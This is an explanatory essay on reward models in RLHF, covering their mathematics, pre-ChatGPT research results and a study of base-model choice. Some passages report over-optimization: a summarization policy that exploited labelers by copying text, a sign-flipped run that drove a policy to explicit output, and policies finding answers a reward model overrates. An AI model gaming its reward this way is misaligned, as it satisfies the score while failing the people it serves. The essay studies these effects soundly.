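# Language Models as Reward Models and the Gains from Human Feedback

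## The question and how a reward model works

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and reward. The program acts, a reward function turns the result into a number, and a training algorithm makes the actions that earned high numbers more likely. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. But nobody knows how to write a reward function for most of what people want from a chatbot, such as a good summary or a tactful letter. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns the reward from examples instead. People compare answers, and a neural network called the reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Its predictions then serve as the reward. Since 2019, the reward model has often been a language model itself.

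One argument about the pace of AI progress builds on that last fact. Large language models represent language and the world far more richly than earlier reward models did, so they should be far better judges, and reinforcement learning should now improve faster than its past progress suggests. A participant in a 2025 forum exchange objected that developers were using human feedback on language models before ChatGPT came out, so past progress already includes this effect.

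### From predicting text to scoring it

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. Its developers cut a very large collection of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjust the network's parameters until it gives high probability to each token in view of the ones before it. This stage is pretraining, and a model that has had no later training is a base model. In symbols, pretraining looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimize

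$$-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}}\;\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of texts and $\pi_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$ is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. The formula contains nothing about meaning or truth. All the same, as Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues point out in *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), large models come out of pretraining with strong semantic representations and a great deal of commonsense knowledge. Predicting text and serving a user are still different objectives, and it is this mismatch that later training has to repair.

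The "rich representations" of a language model are vectors, which are long lists of numbers. The network turns each token into a vector, and each layer updates that vector with information from the tokens before it. The network's output depends on the text only through these vectors. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 774 million parameters, 36 layers and vectors of 1,280 numbers. Its output layer turned the vector at the latest position into 50,257 numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, which determined the probabilities for the next token. For the predictions to be good, this vector has to contain a lot of information about the text so far, including its subject and tone, who is speaking, and perhaps whether an argument has gone wrong.

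Making a judge out of the model takes surprisingly little surgery. Ziegler and colleagues kept the network and replaced the output layer with one that has a single output. The new layer multiplies each of the 1,280 numbers by a weight of its own and adds up the products, and the sum is the score. The weights start at random values, and training on human comparisons then adjusts them along with the rest of the network. Everything else comes from pretraining, and Ziegler and colleagues gave the reason in a clause: the reward model "needs to understand language." A language model with such a scoring layer is a scalar reward model. (Developers can also leave the output layer alone and ask the model for its verdict in words, which makes it a language-model judge.)

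The design has barely changed since. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still describes the standard recipe as a transformer that reads the prompt and the answer and outputs one score at the final token. But the size of the underlying network has changed, and now ranges from 350 million to 70 billion parameters according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026).

Training uses only the score at the final token, so scores for unfinished text can be close to meaningless. Nathan Lambert, who has written a textbook on RLHF, tested this on a publicly available reward model in a 2024 Interconnects newsletter post, *Why reward models are key for alignment*. "I love to walk" scored −0.385. Adding "the dog" raised the score to 2.305, and adding a comma and "what" lowered it to −0.201. These scores don't resemble a person's opinion of the sentence. A reward model is trained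 to score the kind of text that people compared, but it also outputs a number for other text, with no sign that the number is less reliable.

### The pipeline

In reinforcement learning, the policy is what chooses actions. For text, the policy is the language model in training, the action is the next token, and the situation is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. Chaudhari and colleagues note that this space of actions and situations is extremely large by the standards of the field. The vocabulary of Meta's LLaMA model allows about 32,000 actions at every step, and the possible situations include every text a user might type. They conclude that a policy needs pretraining to start with a good representation of that space. Pretraining therefore enters RLHF through both the policy and the reward model, and it is easy to credit one with gains that came from the other.

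Developers usually begin by fine-tuning a base model on human-written examples of good answers, which produces a policy that already gives acceptable answers. They then sample several answers to each prompt from this policy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues mixed summaries from the current policy with summaries from the initial policy, other models and the people who wrote the original Reddit posts.

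Next, people compare the answers. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to score answers consistently, while comparisons were almost as useful as scores in tests on synthetic tasks, so they asked people to choose the best of four answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had labelers rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. Ranking produces these comparisons with little extra work, but those from the same prompt are highly correlated. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfit after a single pass, so they had to process all the comparisons from each prompt together.

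The comparisons are also noisy. Labelers in that project agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Stiennon and colleagues report the same rate among the researchers when they compared summaries. So no reward model can predict such labels perfectly, no matter how rich its representations are.

Developers fit the reward model to the comparisons, then train the policy against it. The policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores each finished answer, and the training algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities towards answers that scored better than expected. All three of these OpenAI projects used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that keeps each shift small. No human takes part at this stage, which is the economic reason for using a reward model. Ziegler and colleagues trained their policies on two million sampled answers but needed only 5,000 human comparisons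 for continuing a text in a set style and 60,000 for summarization.

The cycle can then start again with answers from the improved policy. Repeating it can help because, as the policy changes, its answers look less like the ones people compared, and the reward model's scores become less trustworthy. In one version of their method, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting comparisons throughout the run and refitted the reward model 19 times. They found that this mattered for summarization but made no difference for the simpler style tasks.

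### How comparisons become scores

A comparison gives only an order, whereas the training algorithm needs a number. The bridge is a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that choices between items reflect those strengths with some noise. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the form that reward models use. For a prompt $x$, let $y_c$ be the answer that the person chose, $y_r$ the one the person rejected, and $r(x,y)$ the reward model's score. The probability that the reward model gives to the person's choice is

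$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)}+e^{r(x,y_r)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.2. The difference is 1.0, and $\sigma(1.0)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% probability that a person will prefer A. (The match with the labelers' rate of agreement is a coincidence.) The loss is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31, if the person chooses A, and $-\log 0.27$, or about 1.31, if the person chooses B. Training then adjusts the two scores to lower the loss. The gradient on the scores is proportional to the probability the model assigned to the wrong outcome, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in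 the second. Pairs that the model already predicts correctly with high confidence therefore change it very little.

Suppose a hundred people judge the same pair and 73 choose A. The average loss is then lowest, at about 0.58, when the score gap is 1.0. A wider gap would reduce the loss on the 73 votes for A but add more on the other 27. The size of the gap therefore reflects how lopsided the vote would be, not how much better A is. A trivial improvement that everybody notices gets a wider gap than a vital correction that half the labelers miss.

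The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same result as any other pair 1 point apart. The loss compares only answers to the same prompt, so scores for different prompts can have different baselines. A score of 1.2 on one question and 0.4 on another therefore does not show that the first answer is better. Because the zero point is arbitrary, Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues both shifted all scores so that human-written answers averaged 0.

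The formula gives each answer a single strength, so it combines labelers' differing preferences as if they came from one person. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and themselves, and they made no broader claim.

### What the policy maximizes

If the policy simply maximized the reward model's score, it would soon leave the range of text in which that score means anything. The RLHF objective therefore has two terms:

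$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts, $\pi$ is the policy, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The expected reward is the average score of the policy's own answers, and it pulls the policy towards answers the judge rates highly. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over those same answers, and it pulls the policy back towards the reference model. An answer that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model has $\beta \times \log 10$ subtracted from its score, or 0.23 if $\beta$ is 0.1.

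Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single style of answer and keeps its answers close to those people compared to train the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues used it to limit over-optimization, in which continued training against a reward model raises its score while true quality falls. They also tried a third term that continued some ordinary pretraining alongside the reinforcement learning, because the policy's scores on public language benchmarks had dropped.

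How much the judge matters depends heavily on $\beta$. The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of the course that goes with the textbook, writes as

$$\pi_\star(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Take answers A and B again, with scores of 1.2 and 0.2, and suppose that the reference model is equally likely to write either. With $\beta=1$ the ideal policy writes A 2.7 times as often as B. With $\beta=0.5$ the ratio is 7.4, and with $\beta=0.1$ it is about 22,000. Errors in the score go through the same exponential. At $\beta=0.1$, a judge that overrates an answer by a mere 0.2 makes that answer more than seven times as likely, relative to the others, as it ought to be. Real training runs need not reach this ideal policy, but the formula shows why someone might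 expect a great deal from a better judge. A more accurate score is worth something in itself, and it also allows a smaller $\beta$, so that the policy can travel further before the errors take over.

### Three kinds of reward

The phrase "RL progress" covers training runs with very different rewards. In RLHF proper, the reward comes from a model fitted to human preferences. But human comparisons are expensive, and developers increasingly have language models make the comparisons instead. A language model can label the pairs used to fit a scalar reward model, or its verdict can serve directly as the reward. In both cases the reward is AI-judged. The boundary between human and AI-judged rewards is blurred in practice, since *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* describes preference labels as usually coming from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both.

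A verifiable reward doesn't require a learned judge. A program runs the unit tests, or compares the final answer with the known one, and assigns the reward based on the result. Lambert explains in the lecture that the training loop stays the same, except that a checking function replaces the reward model. In practice, though, several recent recipes, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi, have no KL penalty. Lambert connects the penalty's decline with verifiable rewards being much less prone to over-optimization than reward models. Some systems, such as outcome reward models, combine the two approaches. An outcome reward model is a network that learns from checked solutions to predict whether a new solution is correct, so its training labels are verifiable but its reward is a learned prediction.

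The distinction matters because the argument about better judges applies only to training that uses a reward model. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes the current era as one of reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, and he examines how that kind of training scales. Rich representations may help such a run, but only through the policy, which starts from a better base model. The essay's results are not evidence for or against reward models, because the runs did not use one. Likewise, if people prefer a chatbot's answers after RLHF, that does not show that reinforcement learning has become more efficient at teaching mathematics.

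### Three questions

The argument that language models should speed up reinforcement learning because they make good judges runs together three claims, and each needs evidence of its own:

1. Do richer representations make better judges?
2. Do better judges explain the gains from RLHF?
3. Does the record of past progress already include the effect?

The choice of underlying model clearly affects how well a reward model works. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) fitted reward models to the same preference data from 40 different language models and found that the best choice beat the usual one of similar size by 3% to 14%. But they measured accuracy on a fixed set of pairs, while a policy in training produces new answers. The training algorithm favors the answers that score highest, including any that do so by mistake.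 A reward model can therefore be more accurate on the fixed pairs and still misjudge the answers the policy learns to produce.

Even if a reward model stays accurate throughout training, it may not be the cause of the gains. A newer base model gives developers both a better reward model and a better starting policy, and they will often have collected better demonstrations and more comparisons in the meantime. Stiennon and colleagues increased the size of the policy and the reward model together, so comparing their model sizes cannot separate the two effects. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters but always used 6-billion-parameter reward models, so reward model size cannot explain the differences between their policies. To show that better reward models explain the gains, an experiment has to improve the reward model while holding the starting policy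 and the data fixed, then measure how the answers change.

Good results from such experiments would not show that progress is about to speed up, because a forecast that extends a past trend already includes the effects of everything that drove it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reinforcement learning has been adding ten points a year on some scale, and that four of them come from improvements in judges. The forecast for next year is ten points, including those four. Forecasting more than ten requires a reason to think that the judges' contribution will grow, or that it began too recently for the trend to reflect it. This objection is incomplete, however, because the fact that developers had language models as reward models in 2019 proves that the cause was present, but is little evidence of how strong it was then compared with now. And if the trend comes from runs on verifiable rewards,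 it never included the judges' contribution.

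## Human feedback on language models before ChatGPT

The objection's claim about dates is correct. OpenAI published its first work on training a language model against a reward model in September 2019, more than three years before it released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In between, OpenAI and Anthropic published five more papers in which they built or studied such reward models. Judging how strong their effect was requires looking at the size of the reward models, the number of human judgments they learned from, and the results of the training.

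### Before the judge was a language model

Before the method was applied to language, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to train simulated robots and Atari players that never saw the game score or any other built-in reward. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the one in which better things happened. A reward network learned to predict their choices by scoring every moment of a clip and adding up the scores, and the policy used these scores as its reward. The network was trained with the Bradley-Terry loss that reward models for language still use, with an allowance for people answering at random 10% of the time.

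These networks were tiny. For the robots, each had two layers of 64 units. For Atari, each had four small convolutional layers, which pick out local patterns in an image, followed by one layer of 64 units. Those dimensions imply at most a few hundred thousand parameters. The parameters all started at random values, so everything a network learned about a game came from the comparisons.

Human comparisons were enough to teach simple goals. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were mixed. In Q*bert, the policy never got past the first level. In the racing game Enduro, it beat the standard algorithm trained on the real score, because random driving rarely passes another car and people rewarded any progress towards passing one. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips,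 for which nobody had a reward function, from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour. Labels were already cheap at this scale. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 for computing and $36 for labels at the US minimum wage.

Human feedback was harder to apply to language. By Paul Christiano's later account, a prototype from mid-2017 applied it to LSTM language models, but did not look promising enough to scale up. (An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory. It was a standard design for language models before the transformer.) This result fits the view that human feedback had to wait for better language models, since the same method worked on robots that year and on GPT-2 two years later. But it does not show that the judge was the weak part, because the policy was a weak language model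 too. If a policy hardly ever writes a good answer, even a perfect judge will have few good answers to reward.

### GPT-2 and the copying failure

The 2019 experiments with GPT-2 succeeded in controlling style. After training on 5,000 human comparisons, labelers preferred the trained model's story continuations to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was positive sentiment and 86% of the time when it was vivid description. Quadrupling the number of comparisons made almost no difference. Ziegler and colleagues also trained a policy against a small network that had learned to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews. Labelers preferred the policy trained on human feedback to this one 77% of the time. This result is evidence for using a language model as the reward model, though the two reward models differed in training data as well as in size and pretraining.

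An accident showed more vividly how much the reward model had learned. A coding error flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the policy learned to write fluent text that the reward model scored as low as possible. The instructions had told labelers to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the policy soon wrote only those, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and didn't notice the problem until it had finished.

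The summarization policy, trained with 60,000 comparisons, mostly learned to copy. In its Reddit summaries, 71% of the sentences were copied whole from the post, and in its news summaries 98% were copied whole from the article. Labelers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news articles. However, they preferred the first three sentences of the text to the policy's summary 55% of the time for Reddit and 60% for news.

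One advantage of copying was accuracy. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found only supported statements in 26 of the copying policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries. For a model trained by imitation on human-written summaries, the counts were 8 and 19. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and labelers could quickly check whether a sentence appeared in the original.

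The labelers seem to have shared a standard that differed from the researchers'. Given four summaries of a Reddit post, two researchers chose the same one as best 61% of the time, where chance would give 25%. Two labelers agreed 46% of the time, but a researcher and a labeler agreed only 38% of the time. The margins of error are wide enough to leave some doubt about this difference. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that data quality was the limiting factor. In a separate test, a program labeled comparisons using a known reward function, and 20,000 to 60,000 of these were enough to train a policy almost as well as direct access to that function. The reward model could learn the preferences it was trained on, so richer representations would only have helped it predict the labelers' shortcut more accurately.

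Stiennon and colleagues tried to fix this a year later. They trained labelers in detail, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their agreement with the researchers, which reached 77% on choices between two summaries. They also moved to GPT-3-style models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and started both the policy and the reward model from versions already trained to imitate human summaries. The final dataset held 64,832 comparisons, only slightly more than in 2019.

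This time the policy learned to summarize. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times the size that had learned only by imitation, the figure was 43%. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy did better than the smaller one, and labelers still preferred its summaries about 65% of the time after a correction for their greater length.

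It would be wrong to credit all of this to the larger judge. The labels had improved and so had the starting policy, and the 2019 experiments already showed that the starting policy mattered. When Ziegler and colleagues began reinforcement learning from a model that had first imitated human summaries, the share of whole copied sentences fell from 71% to 6% on Reddit and from 98% to 30% on news. (Their labelers nevertheless preferred the version that copied.)

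### From summaries to assistants

Four papers between December 2021 and April 2022 extended human feedback from summaries to general questions and conversation. The earliest, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), came from Anthropic and trained scalar reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, but no policy. It tested when learning to rank answers works better than learning to imitate the good ones. Ranking did clearly better on tasks where quality comes in degrees, including one that used OpenAI's summary comparisons, about 64,000 of them for training. Ranking was hardly better than imitation on tasks with only right and wrong answers, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests.

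The Anthropic researchers also tried to replace some of the human comparisons with public data. Before fitting the reward model to the final data, they trained it on millions of pairs drawn from Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments, and Wikipedia edits that other editors had reverted as vandalism. With only 500 pairs of final data, this extra training significantly improved accuracy for models above roughly a billion parameters but did little for smaller ones.

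The same paper, written a year before ChatGPT, contains an early version of the argument that better judges should speed up reinforcement learning. Askell and colleagues expected reinforcement learning performance "to improve roughly in proportion with preference modeling capabilities", because a policy's ability to reach good behavior should depend closely on the reward model's ability to recognize it. They did not test this prediction in the paper.

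OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) came out in the same month and used the largest reward model of the period. It gave GPT-3 a text-based web browser and had it answer questions from a Reddit forum, citing the pages it found. The team collected about 21,500 comparisons and used 16,000 of them to train reward models of 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each reward model started from a GPT-3 model that had already learned to browse by imitating people.

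The best WebGPT system used best-of-n sampling instead of reinforcement learning. It wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the 175-billion-parameter reward model scored highest. People preferred these answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Best-of-64 won 68% of comparisons against the same model without selection, and reinforcement learning won 58%. Combining the two gave little more improvement than selection alone.

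Even with a very large reward model in 2021, reinforcement learning produced smaller gains than simple selection did. Nakano and colleagues list several possible reasons. Selection uses more computing power per question, and it lets the system visit many more websites and evaluate them with hindsight. The reward model had also been trained mostly on answers from policies without reinforcement learning, which may have left it more vulnerable to over-optimization by a policy trained on its scores.

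InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues described in March 2022, covered a much wider range of requests, most of them from OpenAI's customers. Labelers ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model. Each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs, for a total of between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, less any ties, though far fewer independent judgments. The paper became famous because labelers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

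The gap was wider between models of equal size. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to get it to follow instructions. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning run took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. These large margins reflect the whole training process, however. GPT-3 had never been trained to follow instructions, and training InstructGPT to imitate human-written answers had already produced part of the improvement before the reward model was used.

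A month later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described Anthropic's version, which used reward models of up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with the assistant and chose between two replies at each turn. In one set of conversations they chose the more helpful reply, and in the other they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful one. A reward model trained on only one set did much worse than chance on the other, presumably because the most helpful answer to a harmful request, such as one for help with a bank robbery, is also the most harmful. Training on both sets solved this, and larger reward models performed better on the mixture.

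Anthropic also updated its reward models and policies roughly every week and collected new comparisons from crowdworkers using the updated policies. Crowdworkers preferred the final assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues caution that this result does not necessarily reflect performance on real tasks. The comparison also did not involve anyone trying to make the model fail.

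### What a larger judge was worth

Two of these projects measured how a reward model's accuracy depends on its size and the amount of training data, with very different results. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Doubling the model's size added about 1.8 percentage points of accuracy, and doubling the data added about 1.1. For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues found that doubling the size added about 0.4 points and doubling the data about 1.8.

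A reward model a hundred times larger gains 12 points at the first pair of rates but fewer than three at the second. WebGPT's reward models were mostly larger and trained on at most 16,000 comparisons, so the amount of data may have limited them more than their size did, and their trend with size was noisy. Either way, the gain from a larger reward model on one task could not be assumed to hold on another.

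Nor could such gains go on for long, because people disagree. Suppose that a share $q$ of labelers prefers the more popular answer in a pair, and that labelers judge independently. Two of them then agree with probability

$$q^2+(1-q)^2$$

The InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If the probability $q$ that a labeler picks the more popular answer were the same for every pair, a judge that always picked that answer would match a single labeler about 84% of the time. If instead all labelers agreed on 46% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, the same judge would match a labeler only 73% of the time. The highest possible match rate lies between these two figures.

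The reward models of 2022 were already close to that range. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. On pairs like these, a perfect judge would therefore have been at most about 12 percentage points more accurate than the reward models, and perhaps only one.

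Averages don't show all the gains from a larger reward model. In one test, Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in accurate summaries. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the original higher 92.9% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model did so 97.2% of the time. When a labeler had slightly improved a summary, the larger model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the human rate of 84.1%. But when the improvement made the summary shorter, the rate was only 62.6%, against 76.4% for people, so the model was still biased toward longer summaries.

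Pairs of summaries from the human-feedback policies were harder to judge, and the reward models agreed with labelers on about 62% of them. ROUGE, an automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one, agreed with labelers only about 50% of the time on these summaries, no better than chance. On summaries from the imitation-trained models, it had agreed with them about 57% of the time.

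InstructGPT is the most awkward case in this history for anyone who expects much from larger reward models, because OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for the 175-billion-parameter policy. Ouyang and colleagues explain that 175-billion-parameter reward models could reach a lower validation loss, which means better predictions of held-out comparisons, but their training was less stable. The instability mattered because OpenAI also used the reward model to initialize PPO's value function, a second network that estimates how well an unfinished answer will turn out. Using the larger model for both networks would also have greatly increased the compute needed for training.

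In preliminary experiments, for which the paper gives no numbers, the smaller reward models led to equally strong policies. This suggests that a more accurate reward model did not improve the policies, but a large reward model that is hard to train is a poor test of what a good large one could do.

By contrast, Anthropic's results suggest that a larger reward model may be more useful during training than its accuracy on a fixed set of pairs indicates. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its answers with the other. The two agreed well for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the independent one. Larger reward models were more robust in this test, perhaps because the policy takes longer to find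 answers that they overrate.

### The state of the art in November 2022

| Date | Project | Reward model and starting point | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | At most a few hundred thousand parameters, random start | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per Atari game | Close to training on the true reward for robots, mixed for Atari |
| Sept. 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | 774 million, GPT-2 | 5,000 for style, 60,000 for summaries | Preferred to GPT-2 86–88% of the time on style, but copied in summaries |
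| Sept. 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | 1.3 and 6.7 billion, GPT-3-style models fine-tuned on summaries | 64,832 | 1.3-billion policy preferred to human summaries 61% of the time |
| Dec. 2021 | Askell and colleagues | 13 million to 52 billion, pretrained language models | About 64,000 for summaries, from OpenAI | Ranking beat imitation where quality comes in degrees; no policy trained |
| Dec. 2021 | Nakano and colleagues | 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion, GPT-3 fine-tuned on browsing | 21,500, of which 16,000 for training | Best-of-64 preferred to human demonstrators 56% of the time |
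| March 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | 6 billion, GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language tasks | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | 1.3-billion policy preferred to 175-billion GPT-3 |
| April 2022 | Bai and colleagues | Up to 52 billion, pretrained language models | Three batches, the last with roughly weekly updates | Preferred to professional writers 57% of the time |

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, used a kind of judge already on this list. OpenAI described its training as the InstructGPT method with slight differences in data collection, and did not publish the size of the reward model. The main change was that many more people used ChatGPT than earlier models.

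By then the pretrained scalar reward model was standard, and every project in the table from 2019 on used one. The largest had 175 billion parameters, more than any in the range that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* gives for 2026. If today's judges are much better than those of 2021, the improvement would have to come from better pretraining, better comparisons or a different way of judging, rather than from more parameters.

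The objection is weaker for products than for research. OpenAI collected its customers' prompts from InstructGPT models that had learned only from demonstrations. Customers used text-davinci-002, which also had supervised tuning, for much of 2022. Its successor, text-davinci-003, added reinforcement learning against a reward model and came out in the same week as ChatGPT. A trend in the models OpenAI sold up to that point therefore includes much less of the effect of reward models than a trend in published experiments, which covers several years of their use.

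None of the reward models in the table generated written reasoning before scoring an answer. Each processed the answer once and produced a number, whether the answer was a cheerful sentence or a long explanation with a mistake in the middle. None of these projects used comparisons made by AI in place of people.

The reward models in these systems learned to predict what people would choose, and none was designed to judge better than its raters. By 2021, raters were starting to have trouble telling the strongest models apart. When Askell and colleagues asked contractors to compare assistants of different sizes, the ratings rose steadily from 197 million to 13 billion parameters but barely moved between 13 and 52 billion. The researchers didn't believe the two largest models were equally capable, and blamed the contractors, who had only simple instructions and a reason to finish quickly. OpenAI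 had WebGPT cite its references partly so that labelers could check claims they couldn't judge on their own, and Stiennon and colleagues had suggested in 2020 that models might one day help people with evaluation. But the work on reinforcement learning from human preferences published before ChatGPT's release contains almost no evidence about reward models that could surpass their raters.

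## What pretraining gives a reward model

Each project before ChatGPT built its reward models from a single family of language models, so the researchers could measure the effect of a larger model but not the effect of better pretraining at the same size. The argument about rich representations depends on the effect of better pretraining, because reward models have hardly grown since 2021.

### Forty starting models

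Ahrabian and colleagues compared 40 language models from ten publishers, with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, as starting points for a scalar reward model. They trained each one on HelpSteer2, a public dataset of about 7,000 pairs of answers with ratings from trained annotators, and searched for the best learning rate for each. They then tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is better, so guessing would score 50%. Its four categories are ordinary chat, harder chat pairs in which the worse answer looks good, safety, and reasoning, which is mostly about whether code is correct.

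The team trained every model in two ways, with the usual Bradley-Terry method and with regression. Regression teaches the model to predict the annotators' ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, then combines the predictions into one score. The reward models trained with regression scored between 53.9% and 88.1%.

Size explains only part of this range. In 2024, Alibaba released three generations of its 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. Reward models trained on the same preference data scored 75.2% when built from the January version, 81.0% from the June version and 86.5% from the September version. The gain of 11 points in eight months therefore came from the language model, as expected from the argument about rich representations. Over the same period, the pretraining text grew from 4 trillion to 18 trillion tokens. But the amount of text cannot be the whole explanation,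 because Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, pretrained on 3.4 trillion tokens, slightly outscored Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, pretrained on 9 trillion.

The study's best-known figure, a gain of up to 14% over the usual choice of a Llama model, is in percentage points. It comes from the Bradley-Terry runs on models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, where Google's Gemma-2-2B scored 69.9% and Llama-3.2-1B scored 55.6%, although the Gemma model is about twice as large. With regression, the best model above 6 billion parameters beat the best Llama by about 4 points.

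The training method mattered as much as the starting model. Falcon3-10B scored 85.9% with regression and 57.7% with Bradley-Terry training, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 83.2% and 68.7%. Ahrabian and colleagues report that the Bradley-Terry runs overfit and were unstable, especially for weaker models. Falcon3-10B's vectors evidently contain enough information to score 86%, so a reward model's low score may mean only that training failed to extract the information in the language model's vectors.

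Ordinary benchmarks predicted reward model quality fairly well. Several had a correlation of at least 0.8 with RewardBench scores, and the most consistent was ANLI, a deliberately tricky test of whether one statement follows from another. Some of this correlation probably arises because larger models do better at everything, and single benchmarks were poor at identifying the best few models. A formula that combined two coding tests, a toxicity test, an instruction-following test and the number of parameters did better. Its top 5 to 10 models overlapped with the true top 5 to 10 by 18% more, on average, than those of the best single benchmark. Adding estimates of what kinds of text each model was trained on cut the formula's average error from 3.2 points to 1.7, which hints that the mix of pretraining text matters as well as the amount. But 40 models is a small sample for fitting such a formula.

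### A jump without more pretraining

The study's title refers to base models, but all 40 were chat models that their developers had tuned after pretraining. The gain across the Qwen generations may therefore come partly from better tuning. To separate the effects of pretraining and tuning, the researchers compared the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B with five chat models built on it. Three of the five are successive stages of Tülu 3, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published the intermediate versions.

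| Starting model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretraining only | 93.9 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 95.3 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
| Tülu 3 after preference optimization | 94.7 | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| Tülu 3 after reinforcement learning | 93.3 | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 80.2 |
| Meta's own chat version (Instruct) | 95.3 | 68.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
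| Hermes 3 | 95.5 | 71.3 | 83.8 | 74.0 | 81.1 |

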